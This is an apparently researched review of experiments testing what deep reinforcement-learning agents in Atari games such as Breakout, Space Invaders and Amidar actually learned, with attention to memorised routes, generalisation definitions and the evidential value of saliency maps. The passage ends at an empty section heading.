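Median times ran from 17 steps to 400. Tosch and colleagues report that an agent trained for 50 million steps cleared one column near the centre very quickly. It was somewhat slower in the column to the left of that and for some bricks in the upper left, and it took about equally long over all the rest. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged. Foley and colleagues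 rejected the hypothesis that their agents exploit tunnels wherever they occur, and wrote that each agent was good at making only one specific tunnel.

The clearing times had been predicted to be symmetric along one or both axes of the wall. Symmetry between left and right is easier to justify, because a mirror image of the board has the same layout and points, and the paddle can reach both sides. An agent that finds the weakest column and works out how to hit it should therefore need about as long for the third column from the left as for the third from the right. Symmetry between top and bottom is harder to justify, because the lowest row is closer to the paddle than the highest.

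The lopsided results rule out a general skill of finishing tunnels equally well anywhere on the board, but they do not by themselves show that the agent ignores tunnels. It might look for them but aim accurately in only a few directions, since nothing in a neural network forces it to play equally well on both sides. Such an agent's shots should still shift towards the gap when the gap moves, even if many of them miss. The researchers saw the shots stay where they were, which counts against this explanation, but they judged this by eye and did not report how often the ball hit each column on each board.

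### Profiting from a tunnel without aiming at one

An agent can score many points from tunnels without aiming for them. Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to send the ball to the left slightly more often than elsewhere. Bricks on the left disappear first, and eventually the ball gets through and scores many points quickly. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to this more likely. After enough repetitions, the agent hits the ball to the left nearly every time and opens a tunnel there in every game. Its actions never have to depend on which bricks are missing.

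This account fits most of the evidence. It explains why DQN always dug on the left, why its value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion, and why each of the Toybox agents had its own usual place. It also explains why an observer would think the agent had a plan, because in an ordinary game the spot where the agent habitually hits the ball is also the spot where the tunnel is nearly open. The two spots differ only when someone puts the gap somewhere else.

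Digging in one fixed place is still a good way to play Breakout when the wall always looks the same at the start, and an agent has little to gain from learning to find tunnels elsewhere. Kumaran and Hassabis were right about what DQN did and why it worked. The word "far-sighted" is harder to defend if it means that the agent anticipated the result and chose its shots accordingly.

### Is the tunnel test fair?

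An agent that always digs on the left rarely sees a wall with a single gap on the right, so its network has had little chance to learn what to do there. A defender of the tunnel claim could therefore argue that the test measures how the agent copes with unfamiliar boards, and that the agent may still aim for tunnels on boards it knows.

The launch-angle test partly answers this objection. The agents coped well with launches they had never seen, so unfamiliar states do not always make them fail. But once the agent has returned an unusual launch, the rest of the game looks much as it did in training, whereas an unusual wall stays on the screen until the agent changes it. Success with unusual launches is therefore only weak evidence that the agent could interpret an unusual wall.

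How much the objection matters depends on what "the agent has learned to tunnel" means. Foley and colleagues start from the principle that an agent that has learned a concept should perform similarly in similar states, and to a person, tunnels on the left and right are obviously similar. If the claim implies that the agent treats them alike, the test is fair and both agents failed it. The test does not refute the weaker claim that the agent responds to a nearly finished tunnel in its usual place.

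A researcher could test this narrower claim on boards that the agent meets in ordinary play, by measuring how often the ball goes to the column the agent normally attacks when that column is full and when it has one brick left. If the ball went there equally often in both cases, the agent would not be aiming for a tunnel even in that column. It would also help to know how quickly people finish the same tunnels, because hitting one particular brick in Breakout is not easy. Neither Toybox paper compares the agents with human players.

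### Breakout with a shifted paddle or an extra wall

A year before Toybox, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) wrote their own versions of Breakout for *Schema Networks* to test whether agents could apply what they had learned to a changed game. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns how the game works and then plans its moves.

A schema is a small rule of cause and effect, for instance that if a ball is just below a brick and moving up, there will be a reward at the next step. The program predicts an event when all the conditions of at least one schema hold. It adds schemas one at a time and accepts only those that make no false predictions in the training data. To choose its moves, it finds the soonest reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. The rules describe what happens when nearby objects meet, so they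 still hold when the paddle or the wall is somewhere else.

After training, the researchers tested both systems on the following games without further learning, which is called zero-shot evaluation:

- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** an obstacle in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** a group of bricks disappears when the ball hits it, then reappears somewhere else.
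- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player must keep three balls in the air.
- **Half negative bricks:** bricks on one half of the wall earn a point each, and bricks on the other half cost a point.

The table gives mean scores per episode, with standard deviations. One version of A3C received only the picture, and the other also received layers marking the objects.

| Game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
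|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The Schema Network had the highest average score in every game. It scored about as well with the shifted paddle as in standard Breakout, where it averaged 36.33. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle or how the paddle controls the ball.

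Their numbers for the first four games do not fully support this. They report no score for A3C in standard Breakout, so it is unclear how much of its poor result with the shifted paddle was due to the shift. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of a standard Atari run, and may have played poorly even without the shift. The two systems also trained on different versions of the game. Some differences favoured A3C, which had twice as many training frames and was scored on the best two of five training attempts, while the Schema Network's scores are averaged over all five. Others favoured the Schema Network, which could rely on a perfect list of objects and a game without randomness.

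The half-negative wall gives a cleaner comparison and bears more directly on aiming. Both systems trained for 200,000 frames on a small version of Breakout in which hitting bricks of two of the eight colours took away a point. In training, these bad bricks appeared at random places, so an agent had to learn which colours to avoid. In the test, they filled one half of the wall. An agent that hit both halves equally often would score about zero, and A3C came close to that with either kind of input. The researchers found that it did not favour the good half. The scores vary a lot, but the result matches the behaviour of the Toybox agents a year later, when where the ball went did not depend on where the profitable bricks were.

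Marcus used these experiments to argue that talk of tunnels and walls credits the agents with concepts they lack. He said DQN had learned "specific contingencies for particular scenarios" and did not understand what a tunnel is. The Toybox results support him on tunnels, but his claim about DQN went beyond his evidence, which came from a different algorithm after a short training run. The success with unfamiliar launch angles also shows that a well-trained agent can learn something more general than a list of known situations. Marcus notes that Schema Networks, which did well on the Breakout variants, apparently could not match DQN's ability to learn many different games.

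### Shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which fire back. Three shields above the ship block shots, so a human player can hide under them. Greydanus and colleagues found signs that agents might use them too. Their half-trained agents focused on the shield in front of the ship, and in fully trained agents both the policy and the value estimate depended on the area above the ship. They suggested that the agent might use this area to judge whether it was safe from enemy fire or had a clear shot.

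Tosch and colleagues tested whether an agent goes to the shields for cover. If it does, removing two of the three shields should make it spend more time under the remaining one. They ran a trained agent with each shield alone, with all three, and with none. They also recorded the ship's horizontal position at every step, because it is hard to tell from a score where an agent goes.

The agent appeared to keep the same preferred positions in all five conditions, whether or not a shield was overhead. As with the tunnels, an agent like this may still benefit from a shield if one of its usual positions is under it.

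Tosch and colleagues acknowledge that an agent choosing actions at random can score fairly well in their version of Space Invaders. If shelter makes little difference to the score, training does little to reward an agent for seeking it. The result may therefore reflect how easy the game is more than any limit on what deep reinforcement learning can achieve.

The test is evidence against the claim that this agent moves to the shields for protection, at least in the situations it covered. The agent might still respond to the shields in other ways, such as holding its fire when one is in the way, which a record of positions would not reveal. The test also did not include smaller changes, such as moving a shield by a few pixels.

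The researchers may also have missed a change in the agent's behaviour, because they compared plots of its positions and did not state how large a shift they could have detected. They could have checked this by running the same test on a simple hand-written program that always heads for the nearest shield. If the plots clearly showed that program's positions shifting when the shields disappeared, the finding of no change in the trained agent would be more convincing. Training a second agent on a harder version of the game, in which an unprotected ship soon dies, would show whether agents can learn to take cover when they have a reason to.

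## Amidar: has the agent learned to avoid enemies or memorised a route?

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid, painting them, and earns points the first time it covers each line segment. Five enemies patrol the same lines and kill the player on contact. In the Atari version, the enemies follow fixed tracks at constant speed, whatever the player does. An agent that keeps scoring must be staying clear of them, but it could do this just by repeating a route that happens to be safe, without having learned to avoid enemies.

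### Why a deterministic game invites memorisation

Like almost all the games in ALE, Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always give the same outcome. The Brute exploits this by memorising moves. In a comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied agents on seven deterministic Atari games. The agents used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The researchers converted each network into a finite-state machine, a diagram of memory states with an action attached to each. At some states, called decision points, the next state depended on what was on the screen. The researchers then deleted all but one of the branches at every decision point, leaving a fixed sequence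 of moves. No agent lost any points. The Pac-Man agent scored 3,060 both with its original 43 decision points and with none, so its score did not depend on its reactions to the screen.

A DQN agent sees only the last four pictures, so it cannot count its steps. It can still follow a memorised route if the picture shows how far along the route it is. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show this in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, walks to the far end and must choose the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its position then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one path to the other. PPO agents trained without the ice received much less reward, because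 they could no longer pick the right goal.

An Amidar agent could use the painted segments, like its position in the maze, as a cue for which way to turn. If it always takes the same route, a particular pattern of paint always appears at the same moment, with the enemies in the same places. The agent can learn that turning left works when it sees that pattern, without learning anything about where the enemies are. Such an agent should make mistakes if someone changes the paint without moving the enemies.

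### One painted segment

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces Intervenidar, a version of Amidar in which a researcher can paint any of the board's 88 segments, add new ones, and move or remove the player and the enemies. By default, a lookup table sets each enemy's position at every moment to match the original game.

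The researchers ran a trained agent from the normal start, then from the same start with one segment already painted. The enemies were the same in both runs, and the second board was slightly closer to completion. The agent's reward in the second run was smaller by an order of magnitude.

A player who understood the game would lose at most the points for that one segment, about 1% of the board. This pair of runs is only one example, so to find out how general the failure was, the researchers needed a way to describe how much a test situation differs from training.

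### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

In most of machine learning, researchers hold back some of the data and test the program on it later. This works poorly for a game-playing agent, because the agent's own choices determine what data it sees. Witty and colleagues instead divide all possible game states into three sets:

- **On-policy states** are those the trained agent meets, with probability greater than a small number α, when it starts normally and follows its policy π.
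- **Off-policy states** are those it does not meet in this way, although some other policy would reach them from the same start with probability greater than α.
- **Unreachable states** are those that no policy reaches from the normal start, but that the rules of the game still cover.

The last condition rules out meaningless pictures, such as a screen of random pixels. These do not correspond to any arrangement of player, enemies and segments, so it makes no sense to ask what the right move is.

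The researchers then define three kinds of success. Their definitions use three versions of the value of a state s: v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the reward to come, v_π(s) is what the agent would earn on average, and v\*(s) is what the best possible player would earn. The versions of q(s, a) are the corresponding values when the first action taken in s is a. The thresholds δ and β are small positive numbers.

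- **Repetition:** |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β for every on-policy state.
- **Interpolation:** |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β for every off-policy state and every action.
- **Extrapolation:** the same two inequalities as for interpolation, for every unreachable state and every action.

In each definition, the first inequality requires the agent to predict its own reward accurately, and the second requires it to play almost as well as possible. Dying does not count against the agent under the second inequality if even a perfect player would die at once.

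An ordinary Atari score measures only repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of the three.

### A small grid world

The researchers illustrate the three sets with a grid on which the agent moves one column to the right at every step, going straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. It always starts from the same square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

Suppose the grid has five rows and five columns, with the start in the middle of the first column and the goal in the middle of the last. An agent that goes straight to the goal visits five squares, which are its on-policy states. Other policies could reach the three middle squares of the second column and every square in the last three columns. Including the start, 19 squares are reachable, and 14 of them are off-policy. The other six squares, at the top and bottom of the first two columns, are unreachable.

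Suppose the agent keeps a table with one number for each square and action, all starting at 0, and explores until every number for the reachable squares is correct. It satisfies repetition and interpolation perfectly. But if someone places it in the top left corner, its table still gives 0 for every move. Moving diagonally down would take it to a square it has explored, and from there it would reach the goal and earn 1, so the correct value for that move is 1, ignoring discounting.

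Most people would not say that this agent generalises, since it has only filled in a table. Extrapolation is the only one of the three definitions under which it does not generalise. Unreachable states also have a practical advantage for an outside tester who can obtain the game but not the training records. The tester can be sure that the agent has never visited an unreachable state, whereas it may have visited any off-policy state while exploring.

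### How the researchers made test states

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. They took states after every 100 steps of play, from step 100 to step 900.

- **Random actions:** the agent plays normally, takes 10 or 20 random actions, then resumes its own policy.
- **Human starts:** the agent takes over partway through a person's game. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers drew their states from 75 of the longer ones.
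- **Agent swaps:** the agent takes over partway through a game played by a different trained agent.

These methods are easy to apply in any simulator, but they change many things at once. An agent that takes over from a person starts in a new position on a board with different paint, so a failure does not show which difference mattered. Machado and colleagues also point out that scores from different human starts are not comparable, because fewer points may remain to be won when the agent starts later in the game.

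The team used Intervenidar to change one thing at a time before play began, producing unreachable states. To see how hard each changed game was, they trained a separate benchmark agent in it. The last column of the table gives that agent's reward as a share of the baseline.

| Change | What the researchers did | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add a segment | Put one new vertical line at a random place | 94% |
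| Move the player | Start at a random free place, not right next to an enemy | 90% |
| Paint segments | Paint one to four segments that do not touch | 77% |
| Shift an enemy | Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its track | 74% |
| Remove enemies | Take away one to four enemies | 14% |

The first four benchmarks show that an agent can learn to play these changed games reasonably well. The last one, 14%, is puzzling because a player who avoids enemies should do at least as well with fewer of them. The researchers do not explain this result. It probably reflects a failure of training, so it does not show how difficult the game is without some of its enemies.

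### What happened to the agent

The main agent was an improved version of DQN, trained for about 50 million actions. Witty and colleagues measured its total accumulated reward, the sum of rewards from the test state onwards, and its value estimate error:

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

Total reward alone can mislead. If an enemy is about to catch the player and no move will help, every agent scores zero. An agent that recognises the situation will predict a reward near zero, so its value estimate error will be small, while an agent that predicts that it will keep scoring will have a large positive error.

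The agent did worst when some segments were already painted or when the player began in a random place. In these tests it mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any segments. Painting four segments removes less than 5% of the board, so the loss of available points cannot explain the poor results. Agents trained on the change did far better in both conditions, so the task was not too hard.

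The agent also overestimated its prospects in every kind of off-policy and unreachable state. In normal play, its errors were small and about equally likely to be too high or too low. Across the experiments, larger overestimates went with lower rewards. The researchers compared the activity of the agent's last layer in each test state with its activity in training states. The agent did worst in the test states that were furthest by this measure from anything in training. States with painted segments and random starts were among the furthest. The agent had evidently not learned to treat a board with one extra painted line as nearly the same board.

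These results are consistent with the agent having memorised a route that it follows by the look of the board. The two most damaging changes were to the paint and the player's position, which an agent would need to tell how far along a familiar route it was. Removing enemies or shifting one did less harm, but removing enemies also removes a danger, which may hide some of the confusion the change causes. A simpler explanation would be that any sufficiently unfamiliar picture disrupts the network, whether or not it has memorised a route.

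In the example games that the researchers plotted, episodes lasted longer after ten random actions than after changes to the board. If the agent had only memorised a list of button presses, the random actions would have put it out of step for the rest of the game, much as sticky actions do to the Brute. The agent was using the screen, but it coped better with small detours than with unfamiliar boards.

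### Which changes in training helped

Witty and colleagues tried three ways of making the agent less brittle. Training for less time helped slightly. The fully trained agent scored highest in the normal game but generalised a little worse than it had earlier in training. Using a smaller network helped somewhat more, especially halving the size of the fully connected layers, which combine the features that earlier layers extract from the picture.

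The largest gain came from taking 50 random actions at the start of every training episode. This agent earned almost twice as much as the baseline agent from human starts and in all the unreachable conditions, and it beat the baseline agent in every test. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the benchmark agent trained on that change. This is good evidence that a narrow range of experience caused much of the brittleness, because the 50 actions changed what the agent saw but not the network or the rules of the game. But the team does not report training each design with several seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

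### Toybox's enemies and the jump button

None of these tests directly shows whether an agent gets out of an enemy's way. Tosch and colleagues wanted to place enemies around a corner from the player, or have them close in from several sides. This has no effect in a faithful copy of Amidar, because the game reads each enemy's position from the lookup table, and an enemy that a researcher moves jumps back to its usual track at the next step.

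They therefore replaced the table in Toybox with rules that depend on where the enemy is, and tested an A2C agent under four kinds of movement:

- **Lookup table:** the enemies follow the tracks from training.
- **Diagonal:** each enemy works its way up or down the board while moving sideways, and turns back at the edges. This is the rule that players believe the original arcade game used.
- **Random:** each enemy picks a random direction at every junction.
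- **Pursuing:** the enemies hunt the player on sight, as in the Toybox script shown earlier.

With the enemies in their usual starting places, the agent made good progress early on under all four rules. Early progress is a poor test of avoidance, because the enemies begin far from the player. Later in the game the enemies closed in, and the agent had fewer chances to score.

The researchers then started the enemies close to the player and were surprised that the agent still did well. Amidar has a jump button that lets the player get past an enemy unharmed, but only a few times. When the researchers looked at the agent's games, they found that it was using up its jumps at the beginning, so they ran both tests again with jumping disabled.

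| Enemies start | Jumping | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | Allowed | Scored easily at first, then less as the enemies closed in |
| Far away | Disabled | Performed about the same |
| Close | Allowed | Did surprisingly well |
| Close | Disabled | Died quickly under all three new movement rules |

The weakness appeared only when the researchers made both changes at once. If they had only moved the enemies closer, they might have concluded that the agent could escape from a crowd, and if they had only disabled jumping, that it did not need to jump. The problem could not be seen from a score, because an agent that jumps when it sees an enemy survives in the same way as one that always jumps in the first few seconds. Comparing how often the agent jumped with enemies near and far would distinguish the two, but Tosch and colleagues do not report this.

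They concluded that their tests had revealed agents that "had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies so much as memorize their observed paths". The first part of this is well supported for the agent they tested, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent had memorised the enemies' paths. An agent that had memorised a safe route of its own would also die when the enemies moved in a new way. Witty and colleagues' results favour the safe route, since changes to the paint hurt performance more than changes to the enemies, but they come from a different algorithm in a different rewrite of the game.

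### What a test may fairly demand

The Toybox tests do not measure generalisation by Witty and colleagues' standard. They write that changing the rules that determine the game's next state is "better described as transfer learning", which means reusing earlier learning on a new task. When they changed the enemies' movement, they let each agent retrain part of its network for 25 million steps before evaluating it, whereas the Toybox agent had no retraining. Tosch and Jensen worked on both studies, so the difference does not reflect a dispute between opposing research groups.

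They make this distinction because a new rule changes what the best move is. Walking through a gap just before an enemy fills it can be safe if enemies follow fixed tracks, but it is risky if they turn at random. An agent that learned to exploit the fixed tracks has not made a mistake. By contrast, if a researcher paints a segment without changing the rules, the agent may soon return to familiar situations, where it can use what it has learned.

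The distinction between states and rules is less firm than this suggests. Witty and colleagues count an extra line segment as a change of state, although it alters where the player can walk for the rest of the game. Toybox's *Config* holds both the board layout and the enemies' movement rules. A programmer could instead make the movement rule a variable in the game state, and an enemy that pursues the player would then count as another unreachable state. It matters more whether the training game gave the agent a chance to learn what the test requires.

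On that basis, if a test keeps the game's rules and the new state is no harder, we can reasonably require the agent to perform nearly as well as before. The agent trained under those rules for millions of steps, and it needs no further knowledge to handle a painted segment or a new starting place. An agent that fails such a test has a real defect in its policy, even if the defect never affects its ordinary score.

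It may be unreasonable to expect the same score from an agent after the rules change, but the changed game can still test a claim about what the agent learned. Someone who says that an agent "avoids enemies" presumably expects it to move away from any enemy that comes close, however the enemy got there. The Toybox agent's quick deaths are evidence against that claim, but they do not show that it played the original game badly.

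Even then, a competent player must be able to pass the test. Five pursuing enemies around a player who cannot jump may leave no escape, and this is hard to rule out without scores from human players. The deaths under the random and diagonal rules are better evidence because those enemies do not hunt the player.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) uses a larger version of agent swaps, applied to simulated robots, to guarantee that a test is passable. The agent under test takes over partway through another agent's successful run, so success from that state is known to be possible. Humanoid robots trained to walk with PPO fell in 3.9% of cases when they continued from their own states, and in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, the rates were about 1% and 3.5%. Whether a narrow policy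 fails therefore depends a good deal on how much error the task allows.

Suau and colleagues offer another compromise. They change the rules, as with the ice in the maze, but only to push the agent into situations that could also have occurred in the original game. In Amidar, briefly forcing the player off its route would meet this condition. Making enemies turn at random would violate it, because the enemies would end up in arrangements that never occur when all five follow their tracks.

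### Later uses of the reachable and unreachable distinction

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) apply the distinction to agents that train from many different starting states. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it from any of the training starts. They trained DQN agents in a small world of four rooms, using 40 starting states, and varied how long the agents kept exploring. Agents that explored for longer scored about the same in training, but they chose the best moves in a larger share of the reachable states and did better from new starting places in familiar layouts. They also did better in layouts they could never have reached during training.

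That last result resembles the benefit of random starting actions in Amidar, where extra experience of reachable states helped in unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) suggests why. In its example, an agent starts from a different side of the board for each background colour. If the agent sees only the best path from each start, the colour always predicts the right direction, and the agent may learn to rely on it. If the agent also explores the rest of the board, it meets every colour with every direction, so it has to learn from its position instead. It is then more likely to cope with a colour it has never seen.

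Their method, which adds a period of pure exploration to the start of every training episode, worked well in that small example. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, test scores seemed to improve in three games and fall slightly in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent often failed to find new situations.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, apply the distinction to agents that do not always see their reward. They simulate a plant-watering robot that receives feedback in some situations and has to guess its reward in others. Sometimes it guesses wrong and behaves badly, which they call overgeneralisation and relate to Witty and colleagues' idea of extrapolation. They address this by training several models of the reward and having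 the robot choose actions that still look acceptable under the most pessimistic ones. The Amidar agent similarly expected high rewards on boards where it then stood still and died.

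## Saliency maps put to the test in Breakout and Amidar

Researchers often use saliency maps to guess what an agent has learned, because making one takes only a trained network and a picture from the game. These guesses can conflict, as they did over tunnels in Breakout. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, then used Toybox to test three claims of the same kind.

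### Four kinds of map

A Jacobian map gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the network's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. For an agent that estimates action values, this is

w = ∂q(s, a) / ∂s

where s is the picture and a is the chosen action. The calculation is fast, but Greydanus and colleagues object that it considers changes with no physical meaning. Altering a picture in the direction of the gradient usually produces something that no longer looks like the game.

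They therefore blur one small patch at a time. If I is the picture, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask with values near 1 at the centre of the patch and near 0 far away, the altered picture is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits:

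S = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ(I) − ℓₐ(I′))²

Repeating this for patches all over the screen produces a perturbation map. A second map uses half the squared change in the value estimate.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) measure the saliency of whole objects instead of patches. Their program finds an object, paints over it in the background colour and subtracts the new action value from the old one. If moving right is worth 12 with a ghost on the screen and 15 without it, the ghost's saliency is −3, meaning the ghost is bad for the agent.

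Attention maps come from networks with a built-in component that gives each region of the picture a weight. The map displays those weights, so making it doesn't require altering the picture. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, 15 of them based on attention.

### A worked example

To illustrate the perturbation formula with made-up numbers, suppose a Breakout agent has three actions and a researcher blurs the ball, the displayed score and a patch of bricks in turn.

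| | Original picture | Ball blurred | Score blurred | Bricks blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for left | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Logit for right | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit for staying still | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Probability of left | 73% | 38% | 70% | 73% |
| Saliency | – | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.50 |

Blurring the ball changes the logits by 1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. The squares of these changes add up to 1.40, and the saliency is half that, 0.70. Blurring the ball also changes the agent's preferred move from left to right, while blurring the score has almost no effect.

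The bricks have the highest saliency, although blurring them does not affect the agent's choice. Blurring raises all three logits by the same amount, and the action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A bright patch on this kind of map therefore shows that blurring changed the network's output, but the agent might still act the same way.

### What researchers concluded from the maps

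Atrey, Clary and Jensen screened 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 claims in these papers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Two of those three claims came from one paper, in which researchers suspected that their agents had memorised their play. They added a pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent left it uneaten. They also turned the formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. The third claim was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface for air. The researchers who made that claim ran more games and found that the agent died mostly from suffocation.

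One paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims, so three in 46 is only a rough estimate for the whole field. Counting by paper gives a similar picture, though, as only two of the 11 papers included experiments.

Some claims would also be hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove that wrong. They suggest writing claims in a fixed form:

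{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The diver claim could then become "*divers* are salient, so the agent has learned *to treat divers and enemies as the same kind of object*, resulting in *firing at both equally often*." A researcher could test this by replacing an enemy with a diver and counting the shots.

### Three classes of intervention

To test such a claim, a researcher has to change the game in a way that is relevant to the claim. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change.

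| Class | Pixels change | Game state changes | Relevant concept changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | moving the player somewhere else |

The blurring used to make a perturbation map distorts the picture into one the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network plays. A semantics-preserving change produces a real picture of a different game state and leaves the concept in the claim intact. In the study of cause and effect, a "fat-hand" change is one that accidentally alters something else that matters, like a thick finger pressing two keys at once.

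The class depends on the claim being tested. Sliding Breakout's wall sideways preserves the tunnel, so it suits a claim about whether the agent recognises tunnels. But it also changes the distance between the tunnel and the paddle, which matters for a claim about how the agent aims.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

The researchers trained one A2C agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, each for 40 million steps. They made Jacobian, perturbation and object maps for each agent. The Breakout maps were bright around a tunnel. Their first hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and steer the ball towards it.

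If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. The researchers slid the bricks sideways in Toybox and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the bricks gave the same result, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

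Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location. They support this with example pictures and plots from particular frames, but do not report how often the effect occurred across many boards.

The experiment also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. Even an agent that could recognise any tunnel might respond more strongly to a tunnel when the ball was better placed to reach it. The Toybox tests of actual play are therefore better evidence that the agent lacks a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

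### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This was surprising because the score has no effect on what happens in the maze. However, it shows how far the game has progressed, so an agent could use it to look up the next move in a memorised route. The second hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its path across the board.

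The researchers changed only the number on the display, in four ways:

- **Resets:** the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random scores:** the score changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed score:** the score stayed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- **Falling score:** the score began at 3,000 and dropped by 1 to 20 points at every step.

They took 50 samples and averaged the agent's real reward and the saliency of the display over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display stayed very close to its normal pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was 0.274 for resets, 0.142 for random scores, 0.041 for the fixed score and 0.119 for the falling score. Even at the highest correlation, one quantity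 accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other.

Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, but their table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. This makes little difference to the result, because with 1,000 time steps even a weak correlation can look significant, especially as neighbouring steps are so alike. Their handling of early deaths is a more serious problem. Once an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so the correlations partly reflect when agents died.

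The experiment supports part of what the saliency map suggested. The map highlighted the score display, and changing the display affected play, so the network was using those pixels. It is less clear whether the agent used the score to keep its place in a route. The researchers single out the resets and random scores as degrading performance. A fixed score hides the agent's progress just as completely, so if it did less harm, sudden jumps in the number may have caused the drop in performance.

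### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player often looked brighter on the maps than enemies far away. The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

The researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency. They then moved enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

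| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint. Its p-value in the table is 0.35, which for 1,000 frames would fit a correlation of about −0.03. If so, only the fourth enemy has a noticeable correlation in the expected direction on the object maps.

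Atrey and colleagues report no correlation on the perturbation maps either, but in their table all five correlations for ordinary play are negative and statistically significant. A person watching those maps would have been right to think that nearby enemies tended to be brighter, although the effect was weak.

That pattern mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. Only the first enemy still had a significant correlation, and it was small. Distance therefore probably didn't make the enemies brighter. An agent on a memorised route tends to meet the same enemy at the same place each time. If its network responds strongly at those moments for some other reason, nearby enemies will look brighter even if the agent ignores their distance.

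### Was the map wrong, or the reading?

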